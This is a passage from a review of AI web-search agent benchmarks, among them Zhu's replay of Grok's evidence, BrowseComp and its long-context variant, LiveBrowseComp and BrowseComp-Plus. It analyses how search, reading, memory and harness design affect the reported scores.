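The scoring explains much of it. The main target excludes whatever is on the Wikipedia page, so the page can only help an agent indirectly, by supplying dates and employers to search for. Without the page, Grok could work those out itself, taking 14.5 search steps per politician instead of 11.2. Gemini also searched more (18.0 steps against 13.5), but its score rose from 0.638 to 0.671 on US politicians and fell from 0.679 to 0.618 on the others. Zhu didn't run the Qwen models without Wikipedia, because the longer runs could overflow their context windows.

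Supplying a page therefore saved Grok some work. The experiment can't show how much a model gains when the supplied text contains the answers, which is what the replay is meant to measure.

### Four models, one agent's evidence

For the replay, Zhu gave all four models the evidence from Grok's runs with Wikipedia, the best of the agent runs, and asked them to write the biographies without searching. The models wrote once from the archived passages, about 30,000 tokens per politician, and once from the full text of the pages Grok had opened, about 300,000 tokens. They also wrote the biographies from memory in a closed-book test.

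The table gives event-level F1, with the score for US politicians before the score for the others.

| Model | Own search | Grok's archive | Grok's full pages | Memory only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.768 / 0.712 | 0.626 / 0.616 | 0.538 / 0.539 | 0.216 / 0.188 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.638 / 0.679 | 0.667 / 0.674 | 0.621 / 0.655 | 0.251 / 0.192 |
| Qwen 3 225B | 0.499 / 0.440 | 0.621 / 0.595 | 0.560 / 0.551 | 0.187 / 0.156 |
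| Qwen 3 80B | 0.510 / 0.412 | 0.572 / 0.554 | 0.551 / 0.528 | 0.194 / 0.151 |

Every model did better with the archive than with the full pages, by 2 to 9 points. The companion study also favored the archive. Coding from archived passages beat coding from Wikipedia pages by 8.5 points of F1, while coding from the full documents beat it by only 3.7, and the archive scored higher for each of the four models. However, someone has to choose the passages, and here Grok had already done that during its search.

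The full-page column is less reliable than it looks for the Qwen models. Zhu gives their maximum context window as 256,000 tokens, so they can't have read an average collection of 300,000 tokens whole. In Zhu, Yang and colleagues' own version of the test, Grok took in 51.2 million tokens in the full-document condition, Gemini 45.3 million, and each Qwen model 29.5 million. In the archive condition all four took in between 23 and 26 million, so different ways of counting tokens can't explain the difference. The Qwen models apparently read much less raw text than the others, or read it for fewer politicians. Either way, the small drop for Qwen 3 80B between the archive and the full pages is poor evidence that it handles long text well.

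### Why Grok did worse on its own notes

Grok had the oddest result in the table. It scored 0.768 on US politicians when it did the research itself, but 0.626 when it wrote the same biographies from the archive of those runs.

This result means that performance on the fixed text isn't an upper limit for every reader. It is possible partly because the agent's coder gets the supervisor's report as well as the passages. By then, the supervisor has spent several rounds working out the order of events and resolving contradictions. The report may also mention facts that the searcher saw but never archived. The key probably helps the agent too, because the facts in it came from what agents found, including Grok.

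The size of the gap also varies between studies. In the companion study, Grok's biographies from archived passages alone were 10.5 points better than its biographies from Wikipedia, and with the supervisor's report added they were 12.6 points better. That is a gap of about 2 points, compared with 14 in *PolitNuggets*, though the gap in recall was larger, at 8 points. The two studies are scored differently because the companion study's key includes facts that are on Wikipedia, which any of these methods can find easily.

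The fixed text is also limited to what Grok found. If Gemini's agent discovered an early job that Grok missed, that job went into the key, and no model reading Grok's archive could find it. The test has no oracle condition, which would supply the documents for every fact in the key. The scores in the two middle columns show how well models read the pages one agent collected, and models might score much higher with better documents. Zhu acknowledges that the experiment can't establish that searching (reasoning through context) is better than working from fixed text (reasoning in context).

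### The long-context paradox

Zhu concludes from these scores that models that read long text well do not reliably search well, and calls this the long-context paradox. According to Zhu, extracting facts from a short, clean text, using tools reliably, and knowing several languages well do predict success at searching. Zhu's explanation is that an agent never has to read 300,000 tokens at once, because it reads a few pages, saves the relevant part, and moves on.

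The explanation is plausible, and Grok's results fit it well. Grok had the lowest score of the four on the full pages for US politicians and the highest score by a wide margin when it searched for itself. Gemini had the highest reading score in both formats and the second-highest score at searching.

But the claim has two halves, and four models are very few to support either of them. Zhu calls short-text reading "strongly predictive" of agent performance. Correlations worked out from the scores in the table are less impressive:

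| Correlation with the model's own search score | US | Non-US |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the archive | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Reading the full pages | −0.05 | 0.51 |
| Writing from memory | 0.58 | 0.99 |

Short-text reading has a higher correlation than long-text reading, but with only four models a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to pass the usual test of statistical significance, and neither is close to that. The model's prior knowledge is the best predictor of the three. Zhu also notices this relationship and suggests that background knowledge helps an agent tell apart people with the same name, write better queries and recognise useful facts. But Grok and Gemini may simply be better than the two Qwens in most respects, in which case almost any difference between the pairs will look like a cause.

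The negative half of the paradox is better supported, because one clear counterexample is enough to refute a rule, and Grok is an excellent searcher despite being mediocre with very long prompts. The Qwen models' full-page scores are doubtful, which leaves Zhu with only two models for judging how often this happens. The largest models of the time were too expensive to include, and Zhu acknowledges that they might show a different relationship.

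### Who gains from someone else's search

The most important comparison for finding and reading is between the first two columns of the main table. When Qwen 3 225B read Grok's archive instead of searching for itself, its score rose from 0.499 to 0.621 on US politicians and from 0.440 to 0.595 on the others. The smaller Qwen model gained 6 and 14 points, respectively. Both Qwen models also scored higher with Grok's full pages than with their own searches. Gemini, a competent searcher, benefited little, gaining 3 points on US politicians and losing half a point on the others.

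So the Qwen models could read well enough to write a much better biography than they managed alone, and a good part of their shortfall came from the search. This doesn't depend on the correlations above, because it compares each model with itself. It is also a fairer comparison than the one in *GSM-Agent*, where the supplied documents contain exactly the facts that the answer requires. Grok's archive has gaps and irrelevant passages like any real researcher's notes. (It is still a selection, though.)

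The models' scores also vary far more when the models do their own searches than when they read pages from the archive. On US politicians, the four scores from the archive lie within 0.10 of each other, while the four from the models' own searches are spread over 0.27. On the other politicians, the spreads are 0.12 and 0.30.

The weaker results outside the US also seem to come mostly from the search stage, when a model has to think of the right Norwegian or Japanese query and pick the right page. When each model did its own searching, Qwen 3 80B scored 10 points lower on non-US politicians than on US ones, and Grok and the larger Qwen each scored about 6 points lower. When the same three models read Grok's archive, the drop was only 1 to 3 points. Reading foreign-language text may still lower scores somewhat. Zhu attributes the weaker results partly to trouble reasoning over evidence in other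 languages, and Zhu, Yang and colleagues find lower recall where more of the text is in other languages.

A replay can also use one reader and several searchers. In *PANINI-DR*, a 2026 paper on a search system of that name, the researchers gave the evidence saved by four systems to a single model, gpt-oss-120b, which wrote new answers without searching further. On one set of questions, the rival system HyMem had scored 0.612 with its own answers, against 0.549 for PANINI-DR. When gpt-oss-120b answered from the saved evidence, it scored 0.419 with HyMem's and 0.547 with PANINI-DR's. The researchers didn't equalise how much evidence each system supplied, so the scores don't cleanly measure search quality. But they do show that notes that serve one system well can be much less useful to another reader, and the models reading Grok's archive may have been at the same disadvantage.

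Better readers don't always make up for a poor search, either. In *SlowLab* (2026), where agents plan a year of experiments that they can't undo, passing one agent's records to other models did not significantly improve the final recommendations overall. The researchers think the problem is more likely where the agents start and what they choose to try.

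## BrowseComp scores with the open web and with search results supplied

Two OpenAI tests separate finding evidence from reading it, much as Zhu's replay does. In BrowseComp, a model searches the open web for an answer. In BrowseComp Long Context, it answers from a long list of relevant search results supplied to it. Developers have published BrowseComp scores for most of their big models since 2025, so there is a good record of how searching has improved. However, the scores depend on a lot besides the model, and they may partly measure memory.

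### Hard to find, easy to check

OpenAI released BrowseComp in 2025. Its 1,266 questions have short answers and cover entertainment, science, history, politics, geography and other subjects (*Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents*, 2025). The question writers confirmed that ChatGPT, with and without browsing, and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research couldn't answer them.

One question asks for the name of a learning institution, with clues that include a three-day event it held in 2002 and a graduation ceremony in 2003. Someone who has the name can check the clues in a few minutes, but the clues are little help in finding it, because thousands of schools held a graduation ceremony in 2003 and search engines have no list of three-day events.

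People find BrowseComp questions very hard. *LiveBrowseComp* (Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports that human annotators solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they were given. They could use web search and had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up.

### The same sort of question with the results supplied

OpenAI introduced BrowseComp Long Context in *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (August 2025). It has two versions, one with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and one with inputs of 128,000 to 256,000.

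| Model | Up to 128,000 tokens | 128,000 to 256,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.0% | 88.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 89.4% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5 nano | 80.4% | 68.4% |
| o3 | 88.3% | no score |
| o4-mini | 80.0% | no score |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.9% | 75.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 89.0% | 81.6% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 89.4% | 19.1% |

GPT-5 scored 54.9% on BrowseComp when it had to search the web itself, according to Wizwand's *Web Browsing and Navigation on BrowseComp*, a compiled table of results. That is 35 points below its score with the shorter lists of supplied results and 34 below its score with the longer ones. The gap was wider for o3, which scored 49.7% when searching and 88.3% with the results supplied.

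The equation for finding and reading gives a rough estimate of how often GPT-5 found the evidence. If it read its own search results as well as it read OpenAI's lists, and never got a question right without the evidence, it found the evidence for about 61% of the questions (0.549 ÷ 0.90). The true share was probably a bit lower, because some of its correct answers must have come from memory or a lucky guess.

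The models' scores hardly differ with the shorter lists. GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest and cheapest of its family, scored within a point of GPT-5. With the longer lists it dropped by 70 points, to 19.1%. GPT-4.1 mini lost only 7 points and GPT-5 about 1, so stronger models could handle the extra text. A small model can therefore do nearly as well as a large one at one length and fail most questions at twice that length. GPT-4.1 did worse than GPT-4.1 mini at both lengths, which is a little strange and a reason not to make too much of differences of a few points.

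### Are they the same questions?

Subtracting one score from the other assumes that the two tests are equally hard, and OpenAI didn't publish enough with GPT-5 for outsiders to check this. The name suggests that OpenAI took the Long Context questions from BrowseComp, but its announcement doesn't give their source or number. LLM Stats' *BrowseComp Long Context 128k*, a page that collects scores, lists 1,266 questions. But the page's description is plainly BrowseComp's own, since it mentions agents navigating the internet, which a model answering from a supplied list doesn't do.

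Any selection of questions for the supplied-text set probably made it easier. OpenAI says it designed the set to have reliably correct answers, so it may have dropped questions with doubtful answers, on which a searching model still loses points. It also needed relevant pages for each question, and questions with many relevant pages are likely to be easier to answer by searching too. The supplied search results were also preselected, like the documents about Kelly and Becky.

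The 35 points are a rough measure of the gap, but the gap is hard to doubt, because the question sets would have to be very different to explain a difference that large.

### From 55% to 91%

Scores with open-web search then rose very fast. The table covers OpenAI's main models, three models from Anthropic and one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Most of the figures come from the developers' own announcements, some of them via Steel.dev's leaderboard.

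| Model | Released | BrowseComp, searching the web |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 54.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 65.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 82.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 84.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 88.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 90.4% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 91.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 90.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 91.5% |

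Scores did not rise with every release. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 79.3%, below the 83.7% of its predecessor, Opus 4.6. The table does not include the current models, which OpenAI presents in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and Anthropic in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, both from November 2026.

Scores with the results supplied had little room to rise. GPT-5.2 got 92.0% on the shorter lists and, according to LLM Stats' *BrowseComp Long Context 256k*, 89.8% on the longer ones. The gap between its open-web score and its score on the shorter lists was about 26 points, down from 35 for GPT-5 four months earlier.

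For later models, scores with search results supplied are harder to find than open-web scores. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it reported a different test of long-context reading. Measured against GPT-5.2's 92.0% with search results supplied, GPT-5.4's open-web score was about 9 points lower and GPT-6 Astra's was half a point lower. By this comparison, almost none of the 2025 gap remains.

GPT-6 Astra scores higher when it searches the open web than GPT-5 does when given the search results. Better searching alone can't explain this, even if GPT-6 Astra found the evidence every time. It must also read better than GPT-5, remember more of the answers, or have been tested on somewhat different questions, all of which are plausible.

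### What goes into a developer's score

A BrowseComp score reflects the whole system, including the model, its search tool, its budget and how it handles a full context window. Anthropic's set-up for Claude Opus 5 used the highest effort setting and allowed up to 10 million tokens per question. Whenever the context reached 200,000 tokens, the harness replaced the history with a shorter summary, a step called compaction. The agent could therefore process about forty times as much text as the longest list in BrowseComp Long Context, but never more than about 200,000 tokens at once. At the list price of $5 per million input tokens, spending the whole budget on input would cost $50 per question, before any discount for text the system has already processed.

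The way a model's context is managed can affect its score a lot or hardly at all. Kimi K3 scored 91.2% with compaction at 300,000 tokens and 90.4% with its full million-token window and no compaction. The 397-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 scored 78.6% with one method of clearing out old material, called discard-all, and 69.0% with another, simple context folding.

Using several agents also raises scores. According to R&D World (2026), Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.0% alone and 93.3% with several agents working together, and Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 84.3% to 88.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol gained less, rising from 90.4% to 92.2% with four agents in parallel.

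A small model can partly make up for its size by taking more turns. AREX-2, a 27-billion-parameter model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, scored 84.0%, about the same as GPT-5.5. Its harness allowed up to 1,500 turns per question.

Fan and colleagues provide the best evidence of how much the harness matters. They ran eleven models in the same harness, allowing each attempt 256,000 tokens and 250 steps, with no compaction. GPT-5.4 scored 72.1%, against the 82.7% that OpenAI reported. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 67.0%, against Google's 85.9%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 61.4%, against 83.4% for its maximum-effort mode in DeepSeek's own test. ByteDance's Seed 2.0 scored 77.3%, the same as ByteDance reported. Differences of 10 to 20 points are as large as most of the gaps between scores in the table of developers' results, so a lead of two or three points for one company's model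 over another's means very little.

OpenAI warns against reading too much into the rise. When it announced GPT-5.4, it said it had tested the model later than GPT-5.2, so the scores also reflect changes in its search system and in the web. Some of the benchmark's answers are now on the web, so OpenAI blocks the sites that contain them, and its list of blocked sites was longer for GPT-5.4. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI published the best score at any effort setting, which is a fair way to show what a model can do but tends to be higher than the score from a typical run.

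The developers' scores show that a well-funded system can now answer about nine in ten of BrowseComp's questions. In mid-2025 the figure was between five and seven in ten, depending on whether one counts GPT-5 or the ChatGPT agent, which scored 68.9%. The whole system's performance is what matters to somebody who wants an answer. The scores are much weaker evidence of how well the model searches, and a blocklist doesn't help when the model already knows the answer.

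### Searching or confirming?

A model may recall a likely answer and then use the web only to confirm it. This works well on BrowseComp because its answers are easy to check. An agent that vaguely remembers the right institution can search for its name, find the event and the graduation ceremony, and finish in two steps. It gets the same credit as an agent that found the answer from the clues. Each generation of models also learns more facts, while the questions stay the same.

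Fan and colleagues looked for this in three ways. They began with a closed-book test on BrowseComp and three other sets of hard questions, counting a question as solved if at least one of four attempts was right. MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of BrowseComp without any tools, and DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 20.4%. With tools, MiniMax reached 73.0% and DeepSeek 69.8%, gains of 28.5 and 49.4 points. The final scores alone would not show how much more DeepSeek gained from tools.

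The closed-book figures are higher than they would be in ordinary use because the models had four attempts at each question. A model that solves 44.5% of questions at least once in four tries could be right on as few as 11% of its individual answers. The prompt also told the models to commit to their best guess. Even so, 20% or more is a high score on questions that people mostly can't answer with two hours and a search engine.

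For the next test, the researchers removed every evidence and gold document from the fixed BrowseComp-Plus collection. The agents could search as before, but only irrelevant or misleading pages remained. On average, six models solved 26.1% of the questions with no tools and 6.2% when searching the altered collection. MiniMax fell from 44.5% to 8.0%.

Fan and colleagues conclude that the agents use search to confirm their own guesses, and drift away from right answers when they find no confirmation. The prompts suggest a more flattering explanation. The closed-book prompt asked for an educated guess when uncertain, while the default search prompt told the agent to cross-check its sources and avoid unsupported speculation. An agent that dropped a hunch after finding no support for it would be following its instructions and doing what people generally want from a research assistant, but it would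 score zero. The experiment does show that these agents don't simply recite memorized answers regardless of what the search returns.

They also found that in more than half of the queries, the key information first appeared in the model's own reasoning and not in a page it had retrieved. The share rose above 60% in later rounds. This fits the objection, but it also fits competent searching, since a librarian looking for that learning institution would think of candidates and check them one by one. Whether guess-and-check counts as cheating depends on where the guesses come from, which a count of queries can't show.

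### Questions about the last ninety days

To keep models from answering from memory, Fan and colleagues wrote a new test, also called LiveBrowseComp. Each of its 335 questions depends on at least one fact from the 90 days before they built the test. The facts come from six continuously updated sources covering news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports matches and earthquakes. The researchers excluded widely reported events, which a model might pick up through late training, and anything whose answer could still change, such as a film's box-office total.

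In one sample question, the task is to name an art film about diaspora and the search for "home". Two production companies made it, one named after a 1970s budgeting method in which every cycle starts from zero. The answer is *Where do I go from Here?*, an eight-minute film released in March 2026.

Three annotators tried each question, and the researchers dropped any that at least one of them solved within 30 minutes. The researchers also ran four models eight times each on every question to look for rival answers, and people then checked whether any other candidate satisfied all the clues. Finally, the researchers searched for older pages that could stand in for the recent ones, and discarded questions that someone could answer without recent information.

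No model got even 2% right without tools. With tools, in the common harness, every model did far worse than on BrowseComp. These are average scores over four attempts for eight of the eleven models:

| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% | 28.9 |
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% | 35.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3% | 41.4% | 27.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 40.0% | 27.0 |
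| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.4% | 38.3% | 23.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% | 13.8 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% | 32.4 |

The other three models each lost 30 to 31 points. (Fan and colleagues put the drops at roughly 25 to 40 points, but their own scores give a range of 14 to 36.)

The new questions seem about as hard as BrowseComp's, since a separate group of annotators solved 31% of them, compared with 30% for BrowseComp, and took about as long. Fan and colleagues therefore attribute the whole drop in scores to the loss of remembered knowledge.

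Remembered answers can't account for the whole drop, however. GLM 5.1 solved 23.3% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions from memory, by a generous count, but lost 34.1 points. Even if it had relied on memory for all of those questions and would have failed them without it, about 11 points would remain unexplained. The same is true of five of the six models with comparable figures, though the margin varies; the exception is MiniMax.

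Partial knowledge probably explains some of the rest, since Zhu's suggestion that background knowledge helps an agent write better queries applies here too. Such knowledge is a normal part of searching well, for people too, but a test on obscure new facts removes some of it along with the memorized answers.

The search tool may also explain some of it. All the agents used the same commercial search service, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a different index could give different results. A little-known film page from last month is more likely to be missing from an index than one that has been online for ten years. The human comparison would rule this out only if the participants had used the same index, and the researchers say only that the participants used web search.

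Fan and colleagues also argue that a model's rank on BrowseComp doesn't reliably predict its rank on fresh questions. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.74, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart. Most of that gap comes from DeepSeek V3.2, which ranked last of the eleven models on BrowseComp and sixth on the new test. Without it, the correlation rises to about 0.92. The top four models on the new test were all in the top five on BrowseComp. So BrowseComp still gives a decent idea of which models search better, but it greatly overstates how often they will succeed on new questions.

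LiveBrowseComp has no version with the search results supplied, so it can't measure the gap between searching and reading. If GPT-5.4 could answer about 90% of these questions from a good list of results, as GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 could on the older set, its gap on fresh facts would be around 47 points, larger than GPT-5's in 2025. The gap would likely be smaller in a better harness, since this one had no compaction and only a fraction of the budget that developers allow. The models tested date from spring 2026 and are older than GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. Low scores here aren't necessarily poor by human standards, since eight of the eleven models beat the annotators' 31%.

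LiveBrowseComp will also become outdated, since facts from early 2026 are entering the training data of newer models, and replacing the questions takes a lot of expensive human work. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026) tries to solve this by automating the process. One agent writes questions from newly published web pages, another filters out sources that are unreliable or too well known, and a third looks for shortcuts that would let a model skip part of the search. The benchmark has 400 questions in English and 400 in Chinese, which the researchers can replace cheaply as they age. The drawback is that no person has to check a question before it is used to score a model.

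## Search agents given the right documents

OpenAI's two BrowseComp tests leave some doubt about the gap between searching and reading, because the question sets may differ and the web changes between one model's test and the next. Chen and colleagues removed both problems with BrowseComp-Plus, released in August 2025 and published in the proceedings of the ACL computational linguistics conference in July 2026. Every model searches the same 100,195 pages. People have checked which pages support each answer, so the researchers can also give a model the right pages for the same questions without making it search.

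### Building the collection

BrowseComp includes questions and answers but no list of the pages that support the answers. One question asks for the title of a research publication from before June 2023 that mentions cultural traditions, scientific processes and culinary innovations. The publication has three authors, one an assistant professor in West Bengal and another with a PhD. The answer is *The Fundamentals of Bread Making: The Science of Bread*.

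Questions like this are designed to make the supporting pages hard to find, so Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 both the question and its answer, and asked it to search the web for a page supporting each clue. For the bread question, the evidence consists of the paper's page, a staff page from an institute in West Bengal and the profile of a researcher with a doctorate from Dublin.

o3 returned no usable evidence for 124 of the 1,266 questions, and the researchers couldn't download all the cited pages for another 137. Fourteen university students then checked the remaining 1,005. They marked the passage that supported each clue and judged whether the pages together were enough to answer the whole question. If they weren't, the students looked for better pages for at least 20 minutes before giving up. This took more than 400 hours and left 830 questions. The rejects included 42 questions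 that relied on distances from Google Maps and 13 with ambiguous answers. In another, the question writer had apparently confused an author with an actor of the same name.

The collection also includes distractors, pages that seem to fit a question but don't. To find them, the researchers had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler ones, such as "What research publications mention Cultural traditions?", and collected up to 100 Google results for each. A page found this way tends to match only one clue. On average, a question has 6.1 evidence documents, of which 2.9 are gold, and 76 distractors.

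The evidence documents for one question average 5,179 words each and total about 32,000 words, or 42,000 tokens, which fits in the context window of most current models. The whole collection does not fit, because it has about 520 million words and is some 16,000 times as long.

### From memory to full evidence

In the standard set-up, each search returns five results, and the model sees only the first 512 tokens of each. The researchers varied what they gave the model, from nothing to every evidence document for the question. The last is an oracle condition, in which the model does not search. The table shows the scores of two OpenAI models and Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba.

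| What the model has | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 3.9% | 26.2% | 1.0% |
| Search with BM25 | 14.6% | 55.9% | 3.5% |
| Search with an embedding model | 35.4% | 70.1% | 10.4% |
| The same, and it can open whole documents | 43.6% | no score | 11.7% |
| All the evidence documents | 93.5% | no score | 83.3% |

A better retriever raised GPT-4.1's score by 21 points, and letting it open whole documents added 8 more. Giving it the evidence directly added another 50 points, more than all the earlier gains combined, and brought the score to 93.5%. GPT-4.1 could answer almost none of the questions from memory, so very little of that score can be recall. The students checked the questions it still got wrong and confirmed that the supplied documents contained the answers. GPT-4.1 also graded the answers, including its own, but in the search conditions other grading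 methods gave nearly the same scores.

Qwen3-32B had a larger gap, and the obvious reason is that it averaged less than one search per question, even though the prompt told it to use the tool. In the first version of their paper, Chen and colleagues report that in the oracle condition the evidence overflowed the model's context window on 50 questions, which accounts for 6 of the 17 points it lost. On the questions whose evidence fit, it got about 89% right. It trailed GPT-4.1 by 25 points when both searched and by 10 when both had the evidence, and more than half of that 10 is due to the overflow.

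The high oracle scores depend partly on how the researchers chose the questions. They kept a question only if people agreed that its pages were enough to answer it, a check that questions typed into a search engine don't go through. A fixed collection that is certain to contain the evidence may also be easier to search than the web. GPT-5 got 59.9% with Google's search tool, 10 points less than it got with the embedding model on the fixed collection.

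In *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) repeated the oracle test with three newer or different models, each of which did both the searching and the reading. They also ran it with the evidence documents translated into other languages, keeping all the evidence for a given question in one language and the questions in English.

| Model | Searching, original evidence | Handed original evidence | Searching, translated evidence | Handed translated evidence |
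|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 32.9% | 90.4% | 11.9% | 77.6% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 38.1% | 94.7% | 15.2% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 38.6% | 93.9% | 18.0% | 89.2% |

With the original pages, all three models score 55 to 57 points higher when given the documents than when searching for them, close to the 58 points between GPT-4.1's oracle score and its score with the same retriever. When the pages were translated, the models lost between 5% and 14% of their correct answers if they had the evidence, and more than half if they had to find it. On the 69 questions whose evidence was in Yoruba, Qwen3.6-35B scored 94% with the documents supplied and 7% when searching.

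Lu and colleagues ran each configuration only once, and 69 questions is a small sample, so the figure for any one language is rough. The design may also exaggerate the difficulty, because they translated only the evidence. The distractors presumably stayed in English, so an English query would match them more easily.

### What GPT-5 already knew

Of the ten models in the comparison, only GPT-5 (26.2%) and o3 (19.5%) scored above 8% without searching. Chen and colleagues say this may mean that OpenAI trained the two models on BrowseComp, and warn readers to keep that in mind when comparing agents.

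The scores can't confirm this. *LiveBrowseComp* suggests instead that a model with broad knowledge can answer many of these questions without having seen them. The choice of questions could also have helped o3, because the researchers dropped the ones for which it had found no evidence. The advantage is probably small, since o3 had the answers at that stage. Whatever the cause, o3's confidence seems to have been a fair guide to which of its answers were right. Its average calibration error, the mismatch between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, was 14% without search. GPT-4.1's was 74%, so it was very confident in answers that were nearly all wrong.

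Memory doesn't explain all of GPT-5's lead over GPT-4.1, though. If each model kept every answer it already knew, then with the embedding model GPT-5 solved about 59% of the questions it couldn't answer from memory, and GPT-4.1 solved 33%. These are minimum figures, because agents sometimes abandon a right answer when they search, as they did in Fan and colleagues' test with the evidence removed. GPT-5 was therefore a much better searcher, though its head start from memory makes the size of that advantage hard to judge from the final scores.

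The closed-book score also matters for the oracle test. A model that can answer a quarter of the questions without documents would do well on the test even if it made little use of the evidence. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B could answer almost none that way, so they are better subjects for the test than GPT-5 would have been.

### How little one search finds

Chen and colleagues tested the retrievers without an agent by using each full question as a single query and measuring the recall of its evidence documents.

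| Results examined | BM25 | Embedding model |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5 | 1.2% | 14.5% |
| Top 100 | 4.7% | 47.7% |
| Top 1,000 | 13.7% | 76.7% |

If every question had six evidence documents, the embedding model would put a little under one of them in its top five on average, and BM25 would put one there for every fourteen questions. The bread question shows why these numbers are low. It describes a publication, but one of the pages it depends on is a staff list entry for an assistant professor. "Assistant professor", "scientific" and "traditions" are common throughout the collection, and the question doesn't contain the professor's name, which would be the useful search term.

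Agents found far more of the evidence than a single query did with the same retrievers. With BM25, GPT-5 made about 23 searches per question, which returned at most 116 results containing 61.7% of the evidence. A single query using the whole question found 4.7% in its top 100 results. With the embedding model, GPT-5's 22 searches found 79.0%, compared with 47.7% in the single query's top 100. The agent and the single query retrieved about the same number of results, so the difference must come from the queries. GPT-5 broke the question up and used what it found to search again, which made up for most of BM25's weakness.

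Better retrievers still helped, and they also saved money. With the embedding model, GPT-5's bill for the 830 questions fell from $400 to $361. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 35.4% to 47.1% when a second model reordered the top 20 results before GPT-4.1 received them, a larger gain than it got from opening whole documents.

The recall figures depend on imperfect labels. *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (2026) reports a gold document that is repeated word for word among the evidence, a distractor that contains relevant facts, and gold documents that lack the answer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some useful pages have no label, because people can't read all 100,000 documents for every question. An agent may find such a page and answer correctly but get no credit for recall. *CORE* (2026), a study of a search system tested on an expanded version of the collection, found recall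 well below accuracy for every harness. It traced this gap to different documents that state the same facts, since an agent needs only one of them.

Chen and colleagues also repeated the single-query test after adding about 9.7 million general web pages to the collection. The embedding model's recall in the top five fell from 14.5% to 11.6%, while BM25's rose from 1.2% to 2.2%, probably because a larger collection gives it better estimates of which words are rare. Qwen3-32B's accuracy with the embedding model dropped from 10.4% to 7.1%. They tried the larger collection with only two weak searchers, so its effect on GPT-5 is unclear.

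### The right page without the right passage

A search tool can find the right page without showing the agent the part that contains the answer. When the tool shows only the first 512 tokens of each document, the answer is not visible in any gold document for 13.5% of the questions. This is presumably one reason GPT-4.1 gained 8 points from opening whole documents, though it opened fewer than two per question.

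Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Programmatic Search Agents*, measured this kind of loss. Their search tool retrieves up to 20 pages per query, keeps the 10 that a ranking model scores highest, and shows the agent only one passage from each, picked by a very small model. The researchers took 128 BrowseComp-Plus questions that an agent built on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had attempted. They then used language models to label the passages that supported the answer or confirmed one of the clues. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash labeled half of the questions and GLM-5.3-Flash labeled the rest, with a second pass as a check.

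At least one such passage reached the tool's last stage on 92 of the questions, for a total of 370 passages. The agent saw 41% of them straight away and 16% after a later search. It never saw the other 43%, although the tool had retrieved the pages containing them.

To find out whether this mattered, the researchers replayed each search up to the first point where the tool left out a supporting passage it had, then continued it in two ways. In the control, the agent got the tool's original response. In the other, the researchers replaced the passage the tool had picked from a page with a supporting passage from the same page. The query, the pages and the number of results were the same in both, and the agent then carried on freely.

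This gave 55 pairs. In 30 of them, the original response contained none of the available supporting passages. The swap raised the success rate in these pairs from 63.3% to 80.0% and cut the number of later search steps from 10.7 to 3.9. In the other 25 pairs, the original response already contained some support, and the agent got 88% right with or without the swap.

The 16.7-point difference amounts to five questions, with 24 of 30 right instead of 19. All five come from the first of two batches. In the second, which supplied 11 of the 30 pairs, the agent got eight right under both conditions. The researchers acknowledge that they combined the batches after seeing both sets of results. The drop in searching is better supported because it appeared in both batches (from 11.1 steps to 2.8 in the first and from 10.2 to 5.6 in the second).

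The experiment shows that a single badly chosen extract can make an agent run several more searches for something it had already found. But some of the restored passages probably contained the answer, and an agent that gets such a passage will stop sooner. A tool has to choose passages without having the answer, so the experiment doesn't show that it could have made the same choice.

*Bridge Evidence* (2026) does the opposite: it deletes one of the ten documents that a search returned and reruns the rest of the attempt. It repeats this for every document at every step, so any change in what the agent does next can be attributed to the missing document. The paper concludes that how useful a document seems in isolation doesn't predict its effect on a search with many steps. For example, a staff page that doesn't answer the bread question can still supply the name for the next query.

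Qian and colleagues propose letting the agent control the selection by writing short programs that filter, re-rank and extract from pages it has already retrieved. The agent can also go back to a page without searching again. Averaged over five models, accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus rose from 47.9% with the fixed tool to 55.5%. The share of evidence documents found rose by only 4.5 points, so part of the improvement probably came from better use of pages the agent already had.

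### What handing over the evidence conceals

An oracle test supplies the evidence directly to measure headroom, the most that a model could gain from a perfect search. GPT-4.1 had 58 points of headroom with the embedding model. The test can't show which part of the search to improve, because it replaces the whole search.

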